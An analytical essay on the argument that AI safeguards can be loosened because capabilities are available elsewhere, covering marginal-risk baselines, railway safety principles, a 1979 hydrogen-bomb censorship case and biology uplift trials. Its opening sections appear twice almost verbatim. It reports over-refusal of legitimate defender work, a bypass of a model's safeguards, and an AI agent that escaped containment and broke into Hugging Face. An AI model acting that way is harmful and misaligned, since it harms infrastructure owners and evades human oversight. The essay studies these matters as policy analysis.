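# The "available elsewhere" argument for loosening AI safeguards

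## What the argument says and what it must show

AI developers use safeguards to limit what people can get from their models. A model may refuse certain requests, or a separate program (a classifier) may block them. The developer may check who a customer is before giving them access to a sensitive function, and it may guard the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run and alter a copy. The "available elsewhere" argument holds that a developer can loosen a safeguard because people can get the same capability from another source. Developers use it about their own products, and customers use it to press developers. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025 at least six companies' safety policies referred to competitors' models in some way.

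A July 2026 incident shows the kind of case that prompts the argument. Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its staff wanted AI models to help them read a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests. The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify) from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They ran it on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reported that this detail drew even more attention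 than the attack.

Many readers took the obvious lesson, that the refusals had kept nothing from anybody and had cost the defenders time in an emergency. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The capability that the restriction withholds exists elsewhere.
2. Those who would misuse the capability can get it there, and will.
3. So the restriction prevents no harm.
4. The restriction has costs.
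5. So it should go.

Lines 1, 2 and 4 are factual claims, and anyone who makes the argument needs evidence for each. The Hugging Face case is good evidence for line 4 and, for log analysis only, for line 1. It has almost no bearing on line 2, because the people who went elsewhere were defenders. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* described the intruder a few days later as an agent built with OpenAI technology that had escaped containment. No would-be hacker had been refused by one company and then gone to another. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

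Line 3 also covers less than it seems to, because line 2 is only about misuse. Some safeguards protect users from the model's own mistakes, such as bad medical advice or a harmful reply to someone in a mental health crisis. This kind of harm grows with the number of people exposed, as Williams and colleagues point out, so another model that gives dangerous health advice adds to the harm even if many such models already exist.

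Few people who use the argument mean "no harm". The company policies that Williams and colleagues quote refer to a "small" increase in risk, or to no "meaningful" increase. That claim is more honest, but it changes the logic. Any drawback is reason enough to drop a restriction that prevents nothing, but if the restriction prevents a little harm, somebody has to weigh that benefit against the drawbacks. When the harm is a biological weapon, even a small reduction in risk may be worth a great deal of inconvenience.

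### The case at full strength

If lines 1 and 2 are true of a refusal, every determined misuser still ends up with the same help. The refusal affects only people who have no second source to hand or are not inclined to look for one, and most of them are honest. Such a restriction only does harm, and the harm can be substantial. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate interactions from a student cyber-defence competition and found outright refusals in 12.2% of them. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told CNA that rules which bind defenders while attackers keep their access to capable models put defenders at a disadvantage, and that the gap will widen as open models improve.

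A refusal may do more harm than inconveniencing honest users, because some of them switch to another supplier. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reported that some security teams switch to locally run open models after a refusal. It also cited Chris Thompson, head of the security firm RemoteThreat, who believes that the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models. A hosted service can watch for abuse and close accounts, but the developer of a downloaded model can do neither. So a refusal that only sends users elsewhere may leave the careful developer less able to see what they do, and give the less careful one more customers.

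I would put two qualifications on this (and both leave a good deal of it standing).

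## What the argument says and what it must show

AI developers limit what people can get from their models. A model may refuse certain requests, or a separate program called a classifier may block them. The developer may check a customer's identity before giving access to a sensitive function, and it may guard the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run and alter a copy. These measures are all called safeguards. The "available elsewhere" argument holds that a developer can loosen a safeguard because people can get the same capability from another source. Developers use it about their own products, and customers use it to press developers. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that at least six companies mentioned competitors' models in their safety policies by October 2025.

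An incident in July 2026 shows the kind of case that prompts the argument. Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its staff wanted AI models to help them read a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading models through commercial services. Because the log was full of real attack commands, the requests were blocked by the providers' guardrails, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify) from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. They ran it on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reported that this detail drew even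 more attention than the attack.

It is easy to conclude that the refusals kept nothing from anybody and cost the defenders time in an emergency. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The capability that the restriction withholds exists elsewhere.
2. Those who would misuse the capability can get it there, and will.
3. So the restriction prevents no harm.
4. The restriction has costs.
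5. So it should go.

Lines 1, 2 and 4 are factual claims, and anyone making the argument must support each with evidence. The Hugging Face case is good evidence for line 4 and, as far as log analysis goes, for line 1. It has almost no bearing on line 2, because the people who went elsewhere were defenders. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* described the intruder a few days later as an agent built with OpenAI technology that had escaped containment. No would-be hacker had been refused by one company and gone to another. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

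Line 3 also covers less than it seems to, because line 2 concerns only misuse. Some safeguards protect users from the model's own failures, such as bad medical advice or a harmful reply to someone in a mental health crisis. Such harm probably grows with the number of people exposed, as Williams and colleagues point out, so a model that gives dangerous health advice can add to the harm even if another such model is already on the market.

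Few people who use the argument carefully mean "no harm". Williams and colleagues quote company policies that describe the increase in risk as "small" or not "meaningful". That claim is more honest, but it changes the logic. Any drawback is reason enough to drop a restriction that prevents no harm, but if the restriction prevents a little harm, someone has to weigh that benefit against the drawbacks. When the harm is from a biological weapon, even a small reduction in risk may be worth a great deal of inconvenience.

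### The case at full strength

If lines 1 and 2 are true of a refusal, every misuser ends up with the same help as before, and the refusal affects only honest users, who lose time or go without. Such a restriction does only harm, and the harm can be substantial. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate interactions from a student cyber-defence competition and found outright refusals in 12.2% of conversations. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told CNA that defenders are at a disadvantage when rules bind them but attackers keep their access to capable models, and that the gap will widen as open models improve.

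Refusals may be worse than useless, because some honest users who are refused switch to another supplier. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reported that some security teams switch to locally run open models, and cited Chris Thompson, head of the security firm RemoteThreat, who believes the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models. Developers can watch for abuse and close accounts on a hosted service, but not when users download a model and run it themselves. So a refusal that only sends users elsewhere may leave the careful developer less able to see what they do, and give a less careful developer more customers.

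This is a serious case, but honest users switching to other models is weaker evidence about misusers than it appears. A security firm has machines, trained staff and a budget, while a lone would-be attacker may have none of these. A locally run model is also not always worse for the honest user. Hugging Face saw a benefit in keeping attacker data and credentials on its own systems. Line 5 also does not follow where the restriction prevents some misuse, because a developer can narrow a clumsy rule instead of deleting it. OpenAI responded to the incident by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, in which vetted security specialists get fewer refusals.

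### The terms, in one worked example

An invented example will help define the terms. Suppose that 100 people want to carry out some harmful task, and that all of them would use developer A's model if it let them. With ordinary tools, such as a search engine and textbooks, 2 of the 100 would succeed. With A's model and no safeguards, 10 would. Developer B offers a somewhat weaker model with no safeguards for this task, and 8 in every 100 people who used it would succeed. Because A's model refuses to help, 70 of the 100 people use B's model and the other 30 use ordinary tools.

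*Uplift* is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools. A's model gives an uplift of 8 percentage points over the search engine and the textbooks, but only 2 points over B's model. *Displacement* is the share of would-be misusers who use another source after the first refuses them, here 70%.

*Absolute risk* is the total expected harm, from one system or from all of them together. While A's refusal stands, the total across all sources is 5.6 successes among the 70 who went to B and 0.6 among the 30 who did not, or 6.2. Without the refusal it is 10. *Marginal risk* is the difference in expected harm between a world with the system, or with the loosened safeguard, and some stated baseline. If the baseline is the world in which A still refuses, the marginal risk of loosening is 3.8 successes. (The word "marginal" means "at the margin". A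 marginal risk can be enormous.)

The *safeguard floor* is the weakest protection for a given capability among the models that misusers can reach. B's model sets the floor because it has no protection. If A drops its refusal, the floor stays the same, but expected successes rise by more than half. People who talk loosely about availability often treat the floor and the risk as the same thing, as though risk could not grow once a single unprotected model existed.

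The arithmetic also shows what lines 1 and 2 have to deliver. Write *a*, *b* and *r* for the chances of success with A's model, with B's model and with ordinary tools, and *d* for displacement. For each would-be misuser, the restriction reduces the chance of success by

(*a* − *b*) + (1 − *d*)(*b* − *r*).

The first term is the gap in quality between A's model and the alternative, which is assumed to be zero in line 1. The second is the share of misusers who do not switch to the alternative, multiplied by the help they miss, which is assumed to be zero in line 2. In the example, the terms are 2 points and 1.8 points. The restriction prevents nothing only if both terms are zero.

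Even this sum makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. Williams and colleagues list conditions under which a developer could lower its safeguards to the level of a competitor with an equally capable model without increasing misuse. Misusers must know about the competitor's model and be able to switch to it easily, and both conditions affect *d*. They must also gain nothing from using the two models together, a condition the formula omits. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions "questionable" and the last "unlikely".

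### Three sources, three weak points

What "elsewhere" refers to makes a large difference to which line needs the most scrutiny.

The oldest version of the argument is that people can already find the information with a search engine. At a private meeting with US lawmakers in 2023, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said that people could use Meta's openly released AI model to get information about making biological weapons. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered by finding the same information through Google, according to Benzinga, which relayed an account in Politico. Nearly everyone can reach a search engine, so line 2 is easy to support here, and the argument depends on line 1. In the notation above, *b* equals *r*, and the restriction prevents the model's entire uplift over ordinary tools, whatever its size. If the report is right, Zuckerberg's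 search showed that certain facts were online, but not that a person with those web pages would get as far as a person with a model that answers follow-up questions about them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a better test because it compares effectiveness. In its account of which risks belong in a safety framework, a model creates heightened marginal risk when it is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

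A developer may point instead to a rival's closed model, which people can use only through the rival's own service. Anthropic did so in June 2026, after the US government put export controls on two of its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said this level of capability was "widely available from other models (including OpenAI's GPT-5.5)". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described the tests behind the claim. In those tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

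That is far better evidence than a search on a phone, though Anthropic ran the tests itself and had good reason to want this result. The tests also cover only one set of tasks. The programmer Simon Willison stresses the difference between a model that can discover vulnerabilities and one that can act on them, which he considers much more dangerous. A rival model may be as good at discovering vulnerabilities but not at acting on them.

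When the rival model is closed, the weak point is usually the word "can" in line 2. The model may have the capability, but the rival's refusals, monitoring and account bans may still restrict its use, and the rival can tighten all three quickly. Anthropic could answer this objection in its own case, because the other models found the vulnerabilities without any bypass. It used the availability argument to oppose the recall of its model, but it did not go on to line 5. Instead, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that the classifier would flag more harmless coding requests.

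The argument is strongest when the alternative is an open-weight model. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gave reasons to expect a steady supply: some developers will release models without safeguards, permissive countries will probably remain even if others legislate, and small teams that hold the weights can remove safeguards cheaply. It is therefore fairly safe to say that misusers with some skill and hardware can turn to an open model, but less certain that they will. They may not know which open model is good enough, and Williams and colleagues think that moving from a closed model to an open one may be relatively costly. Some attackers do use open models. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers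 used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. But counting such attackers doesn't give a displacement rate, because the count leaves out people who gave up after a model refused them.

### One use and many

The discussion so far concerns one developer considering one safeguard while the rest of the world stays the same. A good answer for that case does not settle what happens when every developer reasons this way.

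In another version of the example, A and B have equally capable models, neither has safeguards, and displacement is complete. If only one company starts to refuse, all 100 misusers go to the other and 10 still succeed. Each company can truthfully say that restricting its own model alone would prevent nothing. If both refused and no third source existed, the number of successes would fall from 10 to 2. The argument is therefore sound when either company makes it, but together they are responsible for 8 successes that neither could have prevented alone.

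Small errors and small increases in risk can also add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which developers keep adding minor marginal risks, each acceptable compared with what came before, until the total is substantial. A fixed limit on tolerable risk would guard against this in a way that comparison with models already on the market would not.

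What is available elsewhere also changes. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights. American developers might have pointed to these companies as the "elsewhere". The companies made these changes after the Chinese government proposed banning the export of AI tools capable of serious cyberattacks.

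## Choosing what to compare the risk with

Anyone who says that loosening a safeguard would add little risk has chosen a baseline, whether or not they name it. Comparing makes sense because companies can seldom measure absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, as Williams and colleagues explain, so nobody has the records to calculate their probability. But a tester can give one group of people a model and another only a search engine, and see which gets further with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Absolute risk is also hard to measure in more ordinary uses of AI. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts with an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system. The organisation often lacks the correct answers it would need to score either one, and may have treated the old process as safe merely by convention.

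The result of a comparison depends on what the new model is set against, and a developer has at least seven candidates.

### One model, seven baselines

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a new model, and 1,000 people want to carry out some harmful task. Each uses the best help available, and for now no safeguards hinder them. With the new model, 120 of them would succeed. The figures here and in the table are invented.

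| Best help in the baseline | Successes per 1,000 | Difference the new model makes |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all (textbooks, plain web search) | 20 | +100 |
| A search engine with AI-written answers | 25 | +95 |
| The best models of 2023 | 30 | +90 |
| The best open-weight model | 90 | +30 |
| The developer's own last model | 100 | +20 |
| A rival's model, released last month | 118 | +2 |
| A willing human expert | 400 | −280 |

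The developer could truthfully announce on the same day that its model makes success four times as likely as the models of 2023 did, and that the increase over what people could get last month is less than 2%.

A comparison with *no AI at all* shows how much AI as a whole has increased the danger of the task. This number would be useful to a government deciding how much to spend on defences. It is a poor measure of the release's effect, because most of the extra 100 successes were possible before the release. The comparison can also mislead if the assessor forgets that defenders would have no AI either.

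Comparing the model with a *search engine* tests whether it does more than find published material. This baseline used to be nearly the same as having no AI, but search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links. A control group told to "use the web" may therefore be using a language model too, which would shrink the measured difference for a reason unrelated to the model under test.

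*Human experts* are the natural comparison when attackers are held back by a lack of expertise, because the tester wants to know whether the model can replace a specialist who is hard to recruit. But the bottom row of the table shows that this baseline can be badly misleading. The new model looks like an improvement in safety when compared with a willing expert, even though hardly any attacker has such an expert and anyone with an account can use the model.

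Comparing a new model with the *best models of a fixed past date* shows how much the risk has changed since then. This baseline stays the same when a rival releases a model, so it is useful for tracking a trend. But it attributes to the new model some risk that people already face, and a developer may fairly object that withholding its own model would not return the risk to its earlier level.

Comparing a new release with the *developer's own last model* isolates what the release changes. Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. This is a sensible way to decide how much fresh testing a release needs, but it relies on the last model having been acceptable.

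A *competitor's model* is the baseline in most uses of the available-elsewhere argument. The developer asks what misusers would gain from its model that they could not get from the rival's. The answer depends on the rival model's safeguards as well as its capabilities. If those safeguards stop nine in ten of the 1,000 people, who then use the best open-weight model instead, the baseline drops from 118 successes to about 93. The new model, released without safeguards, then adds 27 successes instead of 2.

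The *best open-weight model* is a more stable baseline, since nobody can withdraw it once it is released. But if many of the 1,000 people lack the hardware or skill to run it, the 90 in the table is too high, and the new model adds more risk than the table shows.

Rivals belong in the baseline only if misusers would use their models instead. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* calls comparison with other developers an excuse for building dangerous systems, and gives the analogy of a badly secured virus laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Suppose that nine other laboratories each have the same risk. The chance of at least one pandemic in a month is 8.6% without this laboratory and 9.6% with it. Its marginal risk is about 0.9 percentage points, almost all of its absolute risk, because a leak from one laboratory doesn't replace a leak from another. The post's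 complaint is fair against a developer that uses its rivals' accidents to excuse its own, but weaker against a claim about misuse, because a misuser can replace one model with another.

### What a complete comparison contains

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known framework for assessing marginal risk. It compares open-weight models with closed models and with older technology such as web search. The paper argues that people who warned about open models had often shown that a model could produce something harmful, but not that this made the world more dangerous than it already was.

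In the main example, from biology, one study had found that open language models could generate accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the public internet. A researcher who looks only at the model's output will call it dangerous, while one who also looks at the web may see no added risk, so the two can keep arguing even though they agree on the facts.

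The framework borrows from threat modelling in computer security and has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how much risk there already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add, in the light of steps 2 and 3.
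5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 2 and 3 give the baseline, and step 1 determines which attacker it applies to. A state weapons programme with its own specialists may gain almost nothing from a model that would greatly improve a lone amateur's chances, so a figure for "marginal risk" means very little unless it is tied to a particular attacker.

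Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies, on subjects including phishing, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons. They judged the analysis in six to be incomplete and insufficient on its own to demonstrate an increase in risk, but they did not call those studies wrong. The paper does not support reading "no one has shown an increase" as "there is no increase". That reading would suit organisations that release or host open models, and several of the 25 authors worked for such organisations, including Meta and Hugging Face. A developer who says that dropping a safeguard would add no risk is also making a claim about marginal risk, and needs to complete the same six steps.

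Two cases in the paper show how much the marginal risk of open models depends on the threat. Kapoor and colleagues found the risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for the job, defenders could use the same tools to patch their systems first, and nobody had produced evidence of malicious users succeeding with open models. They found it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, even though this harm was already available elsewhere in the loose sense. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. But users could now adapt an open image model to a particular person, and once somebody had shared the adapted model, people with no expertise could use it on a phone or laptop.

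The verdict on vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The paper states these assumptions, as step 6 requires, so a reader in 2026 can see what to recheck now that an AI agent system has broken into Hugging Face.

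Kapoor and colleagues also say that the framework has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, so it cannot settle whether to release a model. They add that it deals only with risks somebody has already thought of.

Developers of open and closed models can also use each other's models to justify their own decisions, much as companies A and B could in the earlier example. One developer defends an open release because closed models can already do the same things, and another loosens the safeguards on its closed model because an open one is available. An assessor can avoid this circular reasoning by asking how much risk the two models together add compared with having neither.

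### Fixed and moving baselines

Some of the seven baselines are fixed, and others change with the market. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) treats the choice between the two kinds as an unresolved problem for the industry. It contrasts "static historical standards", which a developer sets at one date and never adjusts, with "marginal risk assessments", which count only what a model adds to everything already available. The names are a little confusing, since a comparison with the models of 2023 also gives a marginal risk, but against a fixed baseline.

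The case for a fixed baseline is that everyone knows what it is, results from different years are comparable, and no developer can make its model look safer by waiting for someone else to release a riskier one. However, the Forum argues that a fixed standard could handicap a developer whose rivals take fewer precautions, and that companies may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international rules. Changes unrelated to AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment, can also mean that an old baseline no longer describes what an attacker could do without a model.

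A moving baseline fits the decision a developer faces, because the developer has to act in today's world and has some reason to ask whether a costly safeguard still changes what misusers can do. But the Forum warns of "risk creep", its name for the "boiling frog" problem, in which no single increase in risk is large enough to cross a company's threshold. It also points out that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. The Forum's warning deserves some weight because its members are large AI companies, which would save money if moving baselines became normal.

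The choice matters most when a policy has a threshold. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards for any model that adds at least 50 successes per 1,000. If the baseline is the best models of 2023, the new model in the table needs those safeguards, and so do the rival's model, the developer's last model and the best open-weight model. If the baseline is the best model already on the market, the new model adds only 2 successes per 1,000 and doesn't need them. A moving baseline therefore requires stronger safeguards from the first company to make a large jump, but not from a company that releases an equally capable model a month later.

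Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, avoids this problem in its threshold for AI systems that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic harm. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. Without some such date, the threshold could stop working once any company's model had crossed it, because a team refused by one developer would "otherwise" have used that company's model instead of recruiting a specialist. The footnote gives the date only as an example and only for this threshold, so it does not commit Anthropic to a 2023 baseline throughout the policy.

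Some developers are less explicit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, while a "pre-AI" baseline might include only the technology of 2023. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so even a "pre-AI" baseline may include a fairly capable model, and assessors should say which models theirs includes. The Forum found similar variety among its members.

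A developer can report both numbers. In the imagined case, it would say that its model adds 90 successes compared with 2023 and 2 compared with last month's rival. The public can learn from the larger number how much protection the task now calls for, and the developer can learn from the smaller one what its own decision will change, provided its facts about the rival are right. Anthropic partly takes this approach in its policy, where it promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if its marginal contribution is limited.

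Fixed baselines get harder to use as they age. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers regularly retire closed models, which prevents other researchers from reproducing earlier results. A tester in 2026 may be unable to give a control group the best closed model of 2023 and have to rely on old results or an open-weight model from the same year.

The Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current "ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would keep standards from falling if the baseline is the best protection in common use, but if it is the safeguard floor, every developer may weaken its safeguards to match those of the least careful one.

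### How European railways use comparison

Transport regulators in Europe make this choice explicit with a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues quote Tchiehe and Gauthier's (2017) definition, under which a new system "must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art".

French law has a very similar principle called GAME, "globally at least equivalent". A decree of May 2003 introduced it for urban guided transport, such as metros and trams, according to STRMTG, the state agency that oversees the safety of these systems. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) explains how to demonstrate compliance under the current decree, from 2017. STRMTG has since extended the principle to automated road transport in its *GAME Implementation guide for automated road transport systems (ARTS)*. Université Gustave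 Eiffel's *System approach to safety* describes work on autonomous trains whose AI functions must be at least as safe overall as conventional ones.

"Globally" here means "overall". A driverless metro can be allowed to introduce a new kind of fault if it removes enough human error to compensate. The operator has to show that the whole system is no worse, which leaves engineers free to change how they achieve safety.

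Whether a rule of "no worse than what already exists" stops standards from slipping depends on the reference system. Imagine three tram networks that have 1, 2 and 5 serious accidents per million journeys, and a regulator that accepts the network with 1 as the state of the art. A new network must do at least that well. If it achieves 0.5, the regulator can adopt it as the next reference, so over time the standard stays level or improves. If the reference is instead the worst network, a new network with 5 accidents is acceptable, the two safer networks may decline to 5 when they renew their equipment, and if a network with 9 ever opens, 9 becomes the standard. Williams and colleagues make the same point about aviation, where they find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

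The principle also needs someone other than the operator to judge the comparison. Under an STRMTG guide, the state's inspection services formally approve the method of demonstration in some cases. An AI developer that compares its model with a rival's usually picks the reference, runs the tests and accepts the result itself.

GAMAB would have to be adapted for AI. A new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk stays about the same if the new train is equally safe. But a new model is usually added to those already in use, so it can meet the standard and still increase harms that grow with the number of users. GAMAB also requires an existing system for comparison. A regulator can compare a driverless metro with one that has drivers, but the first AI system able to do the work of a leading weapons specialist has no accepted equivalent in service. An assessor has to use human experts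 or a fixed date as the baseline instead, and Anthropic's threshold uses both.

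## Testing the claim that the information is already online

People who say that the information is already online usually point to a web page that contains it, as Mark Zuckerberg reportedly did with Google. But a page can state a fact without giving any of the other kinds of help a person needs to complete a task.

### From a web page to a finished task

A harmless example is a woman who wants to rewire her old house. Everything she needs to read is online, but she first has to find it, which is hard if she doesn't know that the thing in front of her is called a junction box. Then she has to discard the pages that are out of date, wrong or written for another country, and put what is left into an order of work. She has to adapt the instructions to her house's aluminium cables, which the tutorials don't cover. When the lights fail to come on, she has to work out which step she got wrong.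 She also needs to be able to strip a cable without damaging the wire.

A search engine mostly helps with finding information. A language model can help with everything up to the last item. It can name a part from a photograph, put steps in order and prompt her to describe what happened when she flipped the switch. It can also describe how to strip a cable, but she has to practise doing it. Skills that people learn by doing or watching are called tacit knowledge. In a biology laboratory, these include keeping a dish of cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy.

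How much a model adds depends on what the user lacks. A professional with a good laboratory may need only one missing idea or an explanation of one failed experiment. A beginner lacks nearly everything, including the tacit skill that a model is worst at supplying.

### The hydrogen-bomb article of 1979

The argument is older than the internet. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small American monthly, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had taken a few undergraduate science courses and had no access to classified documents. He had spent six months working out the design from public sources, visits to weapons plants and interviews. The US government went to court to stop publication.

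In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the magazine's lawyers argued that the article contained only data "readily available to any diligent seeker". The government replied that it could restrict even public information that became dangerous once "drawn together, synthesized and collated". Judge Robert Warren of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government and issued a preliminary injunction.

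Warren's ruling rests only partly on compilation, because he also found that some of the vital concepts were not public. Even where the material was public, he held that Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant information and ask the right questions. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need heavy industry and a team of resourceful scientists. But he worried that it might save a medium-sized nation time by letting it "by-pass blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s whose equation did not fully account for how neutrons from one fission cause further fissions. The point looks elementary now, but no nuclear physicist spotted the oversight for about a year.

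Some evidence supported Warren's view of compilation. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, and none had managed it. Warren also doubted that the information was easy to obtain, because only five countries had the bomb about twenty-six years after the first test. This argument was weaker. By his own account a country also needs factories and scientists, so the small number of countries with the bomb is weak evidence of how much a lack of information was holding the others back.

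The experts disagreed. A group of scientists quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* thought an independent panel might well find that many competent scientists could work out the design from public documents. Morland recalls in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that the physicist Hans Bethe supported censorship, while Ray Kidder, a nuclear weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory, became the star witness for publication. Warren rejected a proposal for the court to appoint its own expert witnesses, reasoning that they would only add more opinions.

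The injunction lasted six months. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to a senator describing what he had deduced from public sources, including his own bomb design, which was not as good as Morland's. A Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September 1979. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. The lawsuit may have helped to spread the secret. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that by fighting so hard, the government had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was broadly right, something nobody could have deduced from unclassified information.

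A language model can compile scattered public information as Morland did, in minutes and for anyone who asks, so a developer cannot defend an answer merely by showing that each sentence in it appears somewhere online. But once somebody has published a complete and correct compilation, refusing to compile it again protects much less. Anyone who claims that information is available should therefore say what form it is available in and since when.

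### A trial with an internet-only control group

Researchers can test the claim with an experiment instead of relying on expert opinion. They give everyone the same task and randomly assign each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. If the assessors don't know who was in which group, the difference in results is a fair estimate of the model's uplift over a search engine.

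Such a trial tests the claim only if it meets two conditions. The control group must have no access to AI, including the AI-written answers on search pages. The model must also run without the disputed safeguard, because the trial is meant to measure what the model would withhold by refusing.

The design is weakest when few participants succeed. Suppose that 5 of 76 people succeed with the internet alone and that the model doubles the chance of success. The researchers should expect about 10 successes in the group that also has the model, and with numbers this small, chance can easily hide the difference. "No significant difference" may therefore mean that the model adds nothing or that the trial was too small to detect its effect. A developer who cites such a result as proof that a safeguard is useless has to show that the trial could have detected an effect worth worrying about.

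The choice of task matters just as much. A written test measures how well people find, select and assemble information, but leaves out tacit skill. A laboratory test includes that skill, but researchers must use a harmless stand-in for safety, and they often supply materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. Participants are usually beginners, so the result may not apply to experts. The trial also tests only the models available at the time, and people can end up quoting the result a year or more after the last session.

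### What the trials have found

The first widely cited trials appeared in early 2024 and used written tasks. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, had teams plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave 100 biologists and students questions about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point accuracy scale, participants with GPT-4 outscored those with only the internet by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 points among students, but neither difference was statistically significant. People cited both studies as evidence that models added little to a search engine. The results are now dated because the models tested are several generations old.

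Developers have since run trials on their own models. In one, which Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The groups were small, and Anthropic was assessing its own product, although the result was unfavorable to the company.

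All of these were tests on paper. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that the few earlier studies in a working laboratory were short or had ten participants or fewer. Their own study was far larger, with 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. They received safety training but no protocols, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

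The control group could use the internet, but with all known AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. In exit surveys, 4 of its 76 members admitted to using AI occasionally. The other 77 participants could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of the model group and 18.8% of the control group would finish. Because so few did, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result therefore supports the "already online" argument less strongly than it first appears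 to.

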